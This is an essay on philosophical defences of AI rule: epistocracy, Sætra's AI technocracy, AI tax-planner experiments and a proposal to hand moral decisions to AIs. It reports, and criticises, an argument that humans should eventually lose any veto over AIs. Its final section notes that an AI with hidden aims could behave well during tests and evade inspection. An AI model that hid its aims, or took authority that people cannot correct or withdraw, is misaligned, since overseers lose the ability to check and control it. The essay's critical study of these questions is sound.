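# Philosophical defences of rule by artificial intelligence: Henrik Skaug Sætra and the argument from competence

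## Epistocracy and the claim that the competent should rule

AI rule is any arrangement in which an artificial intelligence system, not a person, makes binding political decisions. Its defenders mostly argue that if machines came to make better policy than politicians, people would have a reason to let them make it. This argument from competence raises an old question in political philosophy, whether governing better gives a person or a machine a right to govern.

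The Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra applied the question to AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He assumed that AI would one day make better policy than human experts, and concluded that the main political objections to letting AI make policy can be met if people keep control over society's basic values and goals. He did not think the AI of the time could support such a system.

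### The terms of the debate

Sætra calls his proposal an AI technocracy. Technocracy, as he uses the word, is rule by experts in science and technology, who choose the means to goals that others have set. In an epistocracy, political power depends by law on political knowledge or competence. Plato's philosopher-kings are the extreme case, and John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes is a milder one. Technocracy and epistocracy overlap, but the knowledgeable citizens of an epistocracy usually choose the ends of policy as well as the means, while Sætra's machine would choose only the means.

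Legitimacy is a government's right to rule. A dictator may lack it even if he is highly effective and has persuaded the population that he has it. The philosopher David Estlund splits this right into two parts in *Democratic Authority* (2007). In his terms, a state has authority when its commands create moral duties, so that a demand for tax makes it wrong not to pay. It has legitimacy, in a narrower sense, when the process that produced those commands makes it permissible to enforce them. A somewhat unjust tax law can still meet both conditions.

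Instrumentalists about democracy hold that only its results justify it. An instrumentalist who values elections because democracies rarely suffer famines would have to prefer another system that did better on famine and everything else. Non-instrumentalists hold that democracy has value apart from its results. They may say that an equal vote treats each citizen as an equal, even when the voters choose badly. The argument from competence is much easier to defend to instrumentalists, because it holds that competent rulers would produce better results, and instrumentalists judge governments only by results.

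### Brennan's case for restricting the vote

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, has done more than anyone to revive epistocracy as a serious rival to democracy. Brennan (2011) begins *The Right to a Competent Electorate* by arguing that forcing people to submit to the decisions of incompetent voters is as wrong as forcing a patient to accept an operation from an incompetent surgeon or a passenger to sail under an incompetent captain. A vote gives a citizen some say over his own life but also a share of power over everybody else's, and Brennan argues that even a tiny share of such power needs a justification.

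His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When a decision can take away people's life, liberty or property, or greatly change their prospects, and others impose it on them by force, competent and morally reasonable people must make it, and make it in a competent and reasonable way. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
2. Elections are decisions of this kind. Voters choose the rulers, and nobody subject to those rulers can simply walk away.
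3. In existing democracies many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
4. Universal suffrage, as democracies now practise it, is therefore unjust.
5. Limiting the vote to citizens who can show that they are competent may be unjust too, but it is less unjust, and it would probably produce better policy.
6. Restricted suffrage is therefore morally better than universal suffrage, other things being equal.

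Brennan supports the first premise mainly with examples of juries. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that decides on the basis of bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, and the state may not enforce it, even if he is guilty. This remains true even if the same jurors judged other cases well, because the competence principle applies to each decision separately and concerns how people reach it, not whether they get it right. The principle is therefore hard to use in a defence of AI rule that relies on a machine's good average performance.

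The third premise is empirical, and Brennan does not claim to prove it fully. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics, and studies by Andrew Healy in which voters punished incumbents for bad weather. A democrat can reply that ignorant votes are random and cancel out, so that a small informed minority decides the result. Brennan answers that most democratic theorists now doubt that this model fits real elections. If Caplan is right, the model fails because voters' errors lean the same way and so do not cancel out.

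To support the fifth step, Brennan compares a voter examination with voting-age laws. A voting age also draws a crude line and excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote more sensibly than many adults, yet few people think it a terrible injustice. An examination would let those seventeen-year-olds vote. The comparison seems weaker than he allows, because everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, whereas an examination might exclude the same poor districts for generations. Brennan responds that the unequal results would reflect an earlier injustice without adding a new one, just as requiring doctors to have a medical degree is not unjust even though some groups have had less chance to study medicine. He more readily admits the practical risks that a party in power could rig the examination and that nobody knows how well one would work, and suggests trying it first in a single,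 relatively uncorrupt American state such as New Hampshire.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan broadened the claim into a right to competent government, which he says citizens have just as defendants have a right to a fair trial. The book also treats the choice of system as instrumental. In a draft excerpt, *Return of the Philosopher King?*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues that people ought to adopt some form of epistocracy if it would perform better than democracy, with all its realistic flaws; that there are good grounds to presume some form would; and that either system is permissible if the two perform equally well. He says he is not trying to show the stronger claim that epistocracy is superior to democracy.

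The excerpt lists five forms of epistocracy. One restricts the vote to competent citizens, and another gives them additional votes. A third picks citizens by lottery and lets them vote after they take part in exercises meant to build their competence. A fourth leaves lawmaking to a democratic body but lets a council of limited membership veto its laws. In the fifth, everyone votes and takes a quiz, and the score determines how much each vote counts. Human voters keep power in all five, though under the veto they share it with a human council. Brennan does not want a philosopher-king either, because an office with so much power would attract people who abuse it.

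He does not appear to have published a view on AI rule, so anyone who uses his argument to defend AI rule is extending it beyond his own claims. When E-International Relations asked him in an interview to compare epistocracy with technocracy, he preferred epistocracy, complained that most of his friends who praise democracy really want experts to "control and manipulate the population", and did not mention AI.

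### Estlund's question and Brennan's answer

Estlund agrees with epistocrats that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know those answers better than others, but he denies that authority follows from knowledge. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what a man should eat and still have no right to force the diet on him.

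In a debate with Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund used Catholicism to illustrate the fallacy. If knowing best gave a right to rule, we could settle whether Catholics may rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. The argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. Estlund holds that a claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Qualified points of view exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many that are simply wrong. He admits that the boundaries of this range, on which much depends, still need working out.

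Estlund still cares about the quality of decisions. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, since everyone would be equally unable to change the outcome. He defends democracy because it does better than chance and because, among the procedures that qualified people can accept, it is the best at finding good answers. Procedures outside that group may be more accurate, so one can grant that an expert, or a machine, would decide better than the voters and still deny that it may rule. But Estlund does not rule out such authority in advance. In *On Bosses* (2006), another post in the same debate, he insists that his question is not rhetorical and that in some cases it may have a satisfactory answer.

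Brennan agrees that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule, and says that his argument does not depend on such an entitlement. He relies on what he calls the anti-authority tenet, which holds that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies not granting them power over others. Caplan praised this argument in a post on Econlib (2011), where a reader objected that disenfranchising the ignorant still commits the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from expertise. Brennan replied in the comments that the tenet only undermines claims to power and does not imply that experts, or anyone else, should rule.

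He is right as a matter of logic, but once the incompetent have lost their votes, other people still make the laws, and the tenet does not entitle them to do so. The surgeon comparison has the same limit. Nobody may force a patient to accept an incompetent surgeon, but it does not follow that a competent one may operate without consent. So even if Brennan's argument succeeds completely, it could at most disqualify some human rulers. A defender of AI rule needs a further premise to justify putting an AI in their place.

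Estlund has a second argument, which the anti-authority tenet does not obviously escape. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where incompetence begins, so some of them could reject the line that any examination draws. Brennan accepts this for the sake of argument and falls back on his claim that restricted suffrage is the lesser injustice. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* makes the bolder claim that schemes which reduce the power of the ignorant, instead of raising that of experts, are not open to reasonable rejection at all. This is hard to believe, because a citizen who narrowly fails the examination may have a sensible complaint about the questions.

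### Who the competent are, and how to find them

The demographic objection starts from the fact that political knowledge is unevenly spread. Brennan himself expects that the people who passed an examination in the United States today would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and male. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, distinguishes two complaints. One is that such an unequal division of power is unjust whatever its results. The other is that the knowledgeable may not decide better, because they may share biases or interests that outweigh their knowledge.

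Ingham and Wiens, in the 2021 version that Gibbons discusses, make the sharpest objection about results. They argue that whatever leads people to become informed may also damage their judgement. Following politics takes time and a single vote changes almost nothing, so the people who do it are often strong partisans, who tend to interpret the evidence in favour of their own side. They conclude that nobody has shown epistocracy would do worse than democracy, but that there is no reason to expect it to do better.

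Brennan answered both complaints in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). He argues that fairness does not lead to equal suffrage. As for results, he says that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that the case against the rest depends on questionable empirical assumptions. The form with the best chance of escaping it is probably the one that weights votes by knowledge while correcting statistically for race, income and sex. But this correction covers only traits that someone has thought to measure, and Estlund worried in the debate with Caplan that education might correlate with biases nobody has yet identified.

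Gibbons replies that the objection proves too much. Uninformed voters have biases as well, and a diverse electorate may also be polarised. If hidden traits can cancel the benefits of knowledge, they can also cancel the benefits of inclusion, so we cannot assume that a lower voting age, youth quotas in parliament or elected control of the central bank would lead to better decisions. He adds that some epistocratic institutions already have a track record, citing evidence from the economist Garett Jones that independent central banks deliver lower inflation and steadier growth than less independent ones. Gibbons concedes that this evidence lends little support to voter examinations.

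His reply seems correct, but it helps epistocracy less than one might hope. It leaves the two systems level, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to change a country's existing institutions. At present, that means the advocates of epistocracy and of AI rule.

Even if competent citizens exist and would govern well, somebody has to identify them, and Kogelmann (2022) argues in *Finding the Epistocrats* that nobody can. Brennan's own examples of bad electorates include racist and corrupt ones, and Kogelmann observes that a well-informed, clear-headed voter could belong to either. Full competence must therefore include moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it. An examination can test reasoning, knowledge of current events and social science, and perhaps some skill with moral questions, but it cannot test motivation, because people will lie. An indirect sign such as volunteering would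 soon stop working if it earned people the vote, because they would volunteer just to get it.

Brennan could say that no such test is necessary, because research shows that people already vote for what they take to be the national interest. Kogelmann reviewed the studies Brennan cites and found that they do not show this. Several deal with opinions rather than votes. Others do find that material self-interest explains little of people's attitudes, but party loyalty or racial prejudice explains them instead, and these are hardly moral motives.

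Kogelmann himself gives the best reply to his objection, which is that an examination that screened out ignorant and irrational voters might still improve on democracy, even if it let some selfish ones through. He responds that what matters is how often a system produces injustice, not how many kinds of bad voter it admits, just as a car with two faults can crash more often than a car with five. If those who passed came mostly from one group and voted for its interests, the excluded would have no means of punishing them. Participation is unequal in democracies too, and in the American election of 2020 turnout was 70.9 per cent among eligible white voters and 58.4 per cent among the rest. But politicians in a democracy have to take account of eligible people who did not vote, because they might vote next time. Kogelmann admits that he does not know which system would produce more injustice,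 and that there is not enough evidence to settle the question. His objection therefore defeats the case for a perfect epistocracy, which Brennan never promised, and leaves it unproven that an imperfect one would be better than democracy.

Kogelmann also exempts two schemes from his criticism, because neither has to sort competent voters from incompetent ones. One is the lottery, which trains the people it selects. The other is values-only voting, which Brennan counts as a form of epistocracy. Under this scheme, all citizens vote, but only on the broad goals of government, and bureaucrats work out how to reach them. Sætra's AI technocracy divides the work in almost the same way, with a machine in place of the bureaucrats.

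## Sætra's argument for an AI technocracy and the five objections he answers

Sætra expects several of the usual complaints about rule by experts to apply less to computers than to human technocrats, because a machine has no career to protect and no social class to favour. He also does not assume that democracy is good. He argues that anyone who starts from that assumption has to count every challenge to democracy as a harm and never learns why democracy is worth defending.

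### The three premises and the magical decision box

His defence has three premises.

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. The society should implement the policies that do best by this standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering, and social and macroeconomic policy, AI is better than people at working out which policies are best and putting them into effect.

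Sætra tentatively concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. Most of his examples are problems with a measurable goal. A traffic system could raise speed limits when the roads are safe, and a pandemic system could predict outbreaks and adjust the response to the risk a society will tolerate and the economic cost it will bear.

Sætra sets engineering questions aside by asking readers to imagine that a society has discovered a magical decision box. The box, whose origin is unknown, takes in goals, constraints and information and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the goals much better than policies devised by human experts, and nobody has yet found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box arrives at them, even by studying its past decisions. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

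The box avoids several problems that a real system would have. Sætra stipulates that it performs well, which removes the question of biased training data, and that nobody knows who made it, which removes worries about the maker's motives. He sets privacy aside by separately assuming that AI can govern without data on identifiable individuals and without personalised nudges. He compares trust in the box to Leibniz's belief that a good and all-knowing God must have made the best possible world, however bad parts of it look to us. Sætra says that if God had made the box, we should employ it. He is warier of a profit-seeking company, and demands close supervision of any system that people build.

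Sætra calls his defence shallow in two senses. First, the three premises do not make a complete argument until he has dealt with the objections, and AI technocracy is only one of several conclusions they might support. Second, even after dealing with the objections, he has not examined bias, discrimination, agency or liberty in any detail. He also does not know whether optimisation can solve "wicked" political problems, where people cannot agree on what the problem is.

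Sætra assumes the third premise without trying to prove it. He cites AI's victories at chess, Go and StarCraft, and its many existing uses in government, only to show that the premise is plausible enough to explore. He says readers can consider the paper "null and void" if AI never becomes as good as the premise requires, or until it does. So a critic who thinks AI would govern badly is rejecting Sætra's premise, not finding a flaw in his reasoning.

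Even if we grant the third premise, Sætra's conclusion is too broad. AI's superiority in certain areas is a reason to give it power in those areas, but his conclusion covers policy in general. He could narrow it, but then somebody would have to decide which questions are technical enough for AI. Whether drug addiction is a medical or a criminal problem, for example, is an important political question. Sætra can hardly dismiss such decisions as merely technical, because he agrees with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss that technical matters are political too.

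The first premise also creates a bigger problem for Sætra than he recognizes. Many societies hold self-government as a fundamental value. By their own standards, these societies should think less of a policy that their citizens had no part in making, however well it works. Sætra uses a society's values only to judge the results of policies, so he assumes without argument that those values have no bearing on who makes the policies.

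### Participation and legitimacy

The first objection goes back to Aristotle, who held that humans are political animals who realise their nature only by taking part in governing themselves. Sætra states it as the claim that people need full political participation to be satisfied. He answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that a hedonist might gladly exchange political activity for wealth and leisure. He also doubts that much would change for most citizens of modern states if AI replaced the bureaucrats, since they already take little part in politics.

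This last reply overlooks the value of being able to take part. A nurse who has never been to a council meeting can still stand for election when the council threatens to close her hospital. In an AI technocracy she could argue about how much her society should value health, but she could not vote on the closure. Sætra partly concedes this when he says a debate confined to fundamental values might not count as full participation.

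Sætra introduces the objection from legitimacy with the example of a dictator who makes the best decisions but still has no right to rule. When he states the objection formally, however, it becomes a prediction that people "will not deem" a government legitimate unless they participate in it. These are different claims, because a survey could test the prediction, but its results would not be evidence about the right to rule.

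Some of his replies do concern that right. He notes that for Thomas Hobbes, a government is legitimate because of a social contract that gives everyone security, whoever governs. He also appeals to instrumentalism about democracy, but neither reply will persuade someone who rejects both views. Sætra also argues that an AI technocracy would make people more equal than any democracy does, because all citizens would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from making policy. But an absolute monarch's subjects are also equally excluded, and this does not make the monarchy legitimate. It may help that no person would rule, but Sætra's scheme needs a human council to direct the machine, and if that council were small, its members would have far more power than anyone else.

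His main answer is that citizens would still take part in politics by choosing society's values. His example of people shaping an algorithm together is WeBuildAI, a method that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested in 2019 on a service that transports donated food. The people concerned helped design the algorithm, which used a voting method to combine their preferences. According to Sætra, the service became more efficient and people thought its results were fairer. He adds that such participation teaches people how algorithms work, so it could replace some of the political education that citizens now get from democracy.

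The example does not fit Sætra's scheme very well. The participants helped to decide how one small food service should balance efficiency against fairness, which is a much more detailed choice than settling the basic values of their society and leaving the rest to a machine. If citizens had to make similar choices about every hospital, school and tax, they would take back much of the work that Sætra wants to give to AI. The food service also had an aim that hardly anyone would dispute, and governments rarely have such an aim.

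### Machines and morality

Sætra considers the common objection that machines lack the compassion and wisdom that important decisions require, so computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. He replies that nobody could accept this consistently, because it would rule out AI in bail decisions, loan applications and fraud detection, as well as self-driving cars and even brake assist. He adds that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of immorality, which some people would consider an improvement on today's politicians. He also suggests that it may be enough for a machine to follow human codes of ethics without a moral sense of its own, and points out that we do not test politicians for morality before we let them govern.

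The absurd consequences follow only because Sætra has worded the objection so broadly. A driver chooses a car with brake assist, whereas a law binds people who never chose it, so one can object to machines that make laws without objecting to brake assist. Not all the consequences are absurd, since many people do think a computer should not decide who gets bail. The comparison with politicians is also weak, because voters judge candidates' character, however badly, and can remove the ones they misjudged. Sætra ends up treating this objection as a question about who is responsible for what the machine does.

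### Opacity and Danaher's threat of algocracy

If AI makes better policy because it can reason in ways that people cannot, people will often be unable to follow its reasons. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), had already developed this worry into an argument about legitimacy. By algocracy he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them, even if officials still have the final word. He separates two concerns about such systems. Hiddenness is the concern that institutions collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. Opacity is the concern that a system works in ways that human reason cannot follow. His argument is about opacity:

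1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so different products lie side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. He fears that government could gradually end up in the same condition as it adopts one useful system after another. He thinks a government that treats its citizens as moral equals must let them examine and challenge the factors that lead to a coercive system's decisions. Knowing the system's general purpose is not enough, though they do not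 need to know every detail.

Danaher doubts that governments can simply insist on systems that people understand. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms. Machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot say exactly why they produce a given result. Each new algorithm also interacts with many others, so even a patient expert would struggle to understand the whole. Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems. He judges procedures by their results as well as by how they treat people, and he accepts that algorithms can help an understaffed revenue agency catch tax evaders. He is pessimistic because he finds no single reliable way to keep such benefits while preserving participation.

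Sætra replies that we already live with opacity, since politicians cannot follow their economists' technical reasoning and care more about what a new tax system will do than about how it was designed. Danaher, who had anticipated this reply, grants that deferring to experts may be a reasonable compromise between good results and good procedure. But he says that we should probably overcome this deference if we can, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Sætra responds that he is not describing an ideal system, and that he would consider it desirable if AI made government more efficient and left the rest of political life unchanged.

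But other aspects of political life might not stay as they were. A minister can ask an economist for her reasons and then get a second opinion from one of her rivals, but nobody can question the magical decision box in this way. Sætra admits that we know human leaders are fallible, whereas a machine may err in ways we can neither discover nor correct. If so, opaque AI carries a risk that opaque bureaucracy does not, and the faults of the present system do not excuse that risk.

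He also argues that AI is transparent but hard for people to understand. He says a decision is "by definition transparent" if nothing is hidden or secret. This would answer Danaher's concern about hiddenness, but not the problem of opacity. If a government published every number inside a neural network, its citizens would still not know why the network had raised their taxes.

Sætra could find a better reply in Mikhail Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025). Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be bound by such rights and obligations in the relevant sense. He concludes that critics of algocracy need another basis for their case. But the obligations may pass to the people who put the algorithm in charge, who will find it hard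 to meet them if they cannot explain what it does.

### Who answers for the machine

Politicians answer for their bureaucracies because we assume they control them. Sætra accepts that this will not work for a machine that forms policy largely by itself. He suggests that the law could hold the AI's producers responsible, or that a human council could supervise the machine and make sure it does what people want.

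He treats accountability as one of several preconditions for an AI technocracy. People must also keep democratic control over society's fundamental goals, either through a parliament that decides less than it does now or through new forms of digital participation. Someone must monitor the system for bias, discrimination and unintended effects. A backup must allow people to intervene or scale back the use of AI. He gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted machine-learning models trained on data from normal times.

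The council has the hardest job, and it is unclear how its members could do it. Sætra notes that few people can scrutinise such systems, and proposes educating the population. Danaher's doubts about human review also apply, since nobody can review a system that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, courts and citizens will have to rely on their account of what it does, and the specialists will become a new ruling elite.

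The council could instead follow Sætra's advice about opacity and judge the machine by its results. This might work well for traffic, where accidents and delays show up within weeks. But a pension reform takes decades to show its effects, and even then nobody can observe what a different reform would have done. Many of the people owed an explanation would die before the council learned that the reform had failed. If producers were liable, injured citizens could sue them but still could not vote the government out.

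### Whether Sætra has changed his mind

Sætra's later work gives politics a larger role. In *Research in AI has Implications for Society* (2021), he and the legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga defended a division of labour between science, ethics and politics, and argued that the final decision on how and when society uses new technology should be political. But when Sætra presented his 2020 argument in Berlin in June 2022, he still held that the five objections fail if his conditions are met, and added that those who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

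A few months later, Sætra published a comment, *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), with his colleague Harald Borgebund and the Viennese philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. They complain that AI researchers call a system democratic merely because it finds the policy that most people prefer, or because its code is open. They argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and deliberation. People may change their minds when they deliberate, and an algorithm that adds up the preferences they already have leaves no room for this.

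One of the works they criticise is the WeBuildAI paper. They write that participatory coding with no connection to deliberation would be a "hollow form of democratization", which counts against the example Sætra had used to answer the objection from legitimacy. They also write that politics is "not akin to chess". In 2020 Sætra had cited AI's success at chess as a reason to take AI government seriously, and had described most political problems as complicated optimisation problems.

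He nevertheless presented the 2020 argument again at the University of Oslo in spring 2023, this time warning about careless talk of "democratic" AI. That same year, in *Climate change and the political pathways of AI*, Coeckelbergh and Sætra examined the choice between technocracy and democracy in climate policy. They identified two political pathways for AI and questioned the assumptions behind them. One issue they raised was techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems.

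Since then he has mostly written in defence of democracy. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* (2024), he warned that if democracy is valuable only as an effective way to make decisions, it will face challenges as AI improves. He also values the process, because citizens who encounter and puzzle over one another's preferences become curious and try to understand them.

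He applied this standard to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that writes statements on which a divided group can agree. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post published by Communications of the ACM in December 2024, he accepted the evidence that the machine helps people reach consensus. But he argued that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating, and noted that the researchers had not measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another more.

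In 2025 Sætra published a Norwegian book whose title translates as *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*. Interviewed that September for the podcast Pondering AI (*The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*), he said that every democracy contains some technocracy but that we should be "wary of trying to go all out". He added that a society keeps remaking its goals through the messy process of democracy, so nobody can fix them in advance for an efficient system to pursue. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 scheme, in which people set the goals and a machine does the rest.

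He also worries that people who let AI read, analyse and write for them are losing skills that citizens need. If he is right, the backup he required in 2020 would weaken the longer the machine governed, because the people who had to take over would be out of practice.

Sætra has not turned against every use of AI in politics. With Summerfield, Argyle and others, he co-wrote *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), which argues that AI could strengthen public debate and help people find common ground. He has not retracted his 2020 argument, which was always conditional, but he is now much less optimistic. He no longer accepts WeBuildAI as an adequate model of participation, and he doubts that a society can settle its goals separately from day-to-day politics. In Berlin he had said that democracy might need stronger defences, and he has tried to provide them in much of his work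 since then.

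## Would AI govern more competently and more impartially?

To make his premise about AI's competence plausible, Sætra also cites an experiment in which a machine set taxes, a task closer to governing than chess is.

### A machine that sets taxes

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Harvard University and the software company Salesforce built a simulated economy with four workers. The workers gather wood and stone on a small map, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. The least skilled earns 11.3 coins a house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to earn as much as it can with as little labour as possible. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner has data on what the workers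 own and trade, but not on how skilled they are. It learns at the same time as the workers, because they change their behaviour when taxes change.

The planner's goal is to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when everyone owns the same amount.

The strongest rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate on the next coin of income for someone who earns z:

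τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z))

Here G(z) is the weight society gives to the welfare of people who earn more than z, α(z) describes the shape of the income distribution around z, and e(z) measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. The tax rate is higher when society gives less weight to the rich and lower when people cut back their work more in response to taxes.

The AI planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula. Compared with an economy without taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. But the comparison favoured the planner, which was trained on the measure used for scoring, while the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare. In a 2021 paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues gave the formula a better chance by searching for the value of e that suited each goal. The planner still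 scored 12 per cent higher with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. When the goal was a sum of welfare weighted towards the poor, its lead with ten workers was only about 2 per cent.

The 2020 paper also reports a trial in which people played the game online for real money. One of the AI's tax schedules did about as well as the Saez formula on productivity times equality, and better than all its rivals on welfare weighted towards the poor. This is encouraging, since Zheng and colleagues had not retrained the AI for human players. But they had removed trading from the game and kept the schedule fixed, so the trial did not test a planner that responds to events. People also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not, such as blocking one another's access to resources. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

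Later work makes the planner look less like a skilled policymaker. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced everything the planner observes with meaningless constants, and its performance did not suffer. It had apparently found a good set of tax rates for one small simulated world without needing to observe the economy. In two of three other simulated environments, a much simpler trial-and-error method matched or beat it. The economist Pranjal Rawat, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), calls the original result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on how one measures welfare and on workers responding only in ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers have other options, such as emigrating or hiring an accountant.

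Newer experiments use language models as planners. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small model set taxes for 100 simulated workers, whom the same model also played. In one test its schedule raised their measure of welfare by 93 per cent over the American federal tax rates, while a schedule from a systematic search in the spirit of Saez raised it by 114 per cent. They report an improvement on Saez in their abstract, but the Saez approach scores higher in their direct comparisons. The gain over the American rates is also less impressive than it sounds, because Congress did not write the tax code to maximise this measure. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model that could simulate the effects of tax policies before choosing one scored about 6 per cent higher than a model that chose directly. The only goal was GDP, and because the experiment compared two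 ways of using AI, it does not show how either would compare with a finance ministry.

These experiments make it plausible that AI could help design taxes, and the older ones used models far weaker than today's. None of the experiments tested an AI's policy on a real economy, so Sætra's premise remains an assumption.

### Choosing the formula

Even a perfect planner needs a goal specified in much more detail than citizens usually give. Suppose a society has decided it values both prosperity and equality, and its machine has found two policies.

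| Policy | Productivity | Equality | Productivity × equality | Productivity² × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 6,000 |
| B | 80 | 0.80 | 64 | 5,120 |

The machine will choose B if it multiplies productivity by equality, but A if it squares productivity first. Both formulas reward prosperity and equality, so the society's stated values do not determine which one to use. The choice switches from B to A when the exponent on productivity passes about 1.29. Economic skill cannot determine what the exponent should be, so whoever writes the formula makes a political decision.

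In the experiments, too, the ranking of the tax systems depended on the goal. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez taxes always beat the American ones when the goal was welfare weighted towards the poor, but that the American taxes often did better when the goal was productivity times equality. The Saez formula cannot be used to set taxes until somebody decides how much the welfare of the rich should count.

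Sætra could reply that citizens should choose the formula too. But hardly anyone could vote sensibly on an exponent without knowing how it would affect taxes and wages. The machine could show citizens policies A and B and let them pick, but then, as with WeBuildAI, they would be doing much of the work meant for the machine. It could still use its competence to save them a great deal of work by discarding any policy that is worse than another on every count, but that is a much smaller role than forming and enacting policy.

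Ognjen Arandjelovic, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, argues in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (2021) that we should use AI to help replace democracy with something better. He thinks most voters lack the understanding that politics requires, and notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug. He favours a mixed constitution, with democratic decisions in some areas and expert or randomly selected bodies in others. But he says we should firmly reject letting AI make legislative decisions, at least if the AI is not sentient, and he would not welcome sentient AI either.

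Arandjelovic also argues that science cannot determine how to weigh one life against another, or the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents. He thinks such questions require years of philosophical training. Defenders of AI rule could reply that a machine might be better at philosophy than we are.

### Handing over the goals as well

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay defends a far larger role for AI than Sætra's AI technocracy, since the AIs would make most high-stakes decisions and also work out which goals are worth pursuing, changing their values in response to good arguments.

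Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to surpass people in three ways. The first is virtue, because humans did not evolve to be good, whereas developers can build AI with moral aims in mind. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The second is intelligence, which future governments will need for problems such as dividing up the resources of space. The third is speed, because some threats may develop faster than any human can respond.

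The essay sets six conditions for handing over:

1. There is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing aims of their own.
2. They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths.
3. They remain willing to revise their values and do not lock them in.
4. Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would take over, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
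6. They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on important decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog allows for compromise. People might keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, and an early handover should include a legal way for humans to take power back. But once AIs are clearly better, Bentham's Bulldog does not want people to have the last word, and compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes, without proving it, that people could recognise better moral judgement the way they recognise better chess. A beginner can see that Carlsen is better without understanding his moves because everyone agrees on what it is to win at chess, but there is no agreed test of moral judgement.

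This creates a difficulty for the second condition. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing the AIs on philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs outperform the best humans. But the handover is supposed to bring the most benefit where AIs reach moral conclusions that most people reject, for example about the suffering of wild animals. People would find it hardest to tell a moral discovery from a mistake in these cases. A good record on questions we can already answer would be some evidence, but perhaps not enough to justify transferring this much power.

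### Can anyone test for competence?

Sætra stipulates that his magical decision box passes rigorous tests. A real machine would actually have to pass them, and its examiners would need to know both that it can make good policy and that it would continue to do so once it had power. The second is harder to establish, because a machine with bad aims would have a strong reason to behave well during the test.

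Bentham's Bulldog suggests two kinds of evidence about a machine's aims. One is consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where it could misbehave. This is weak evidence if the machine can tell when people are testing it. The other is research that reveals its motives by examining its inner workings, which is impossible for a machine as opaque as Sætra's box.

A weak machine with bad aims is fairly safe because it can do little harm. Defenders of AI rule cannot rely on this safeguard, since they want to give power to machines more capable than any human expert.

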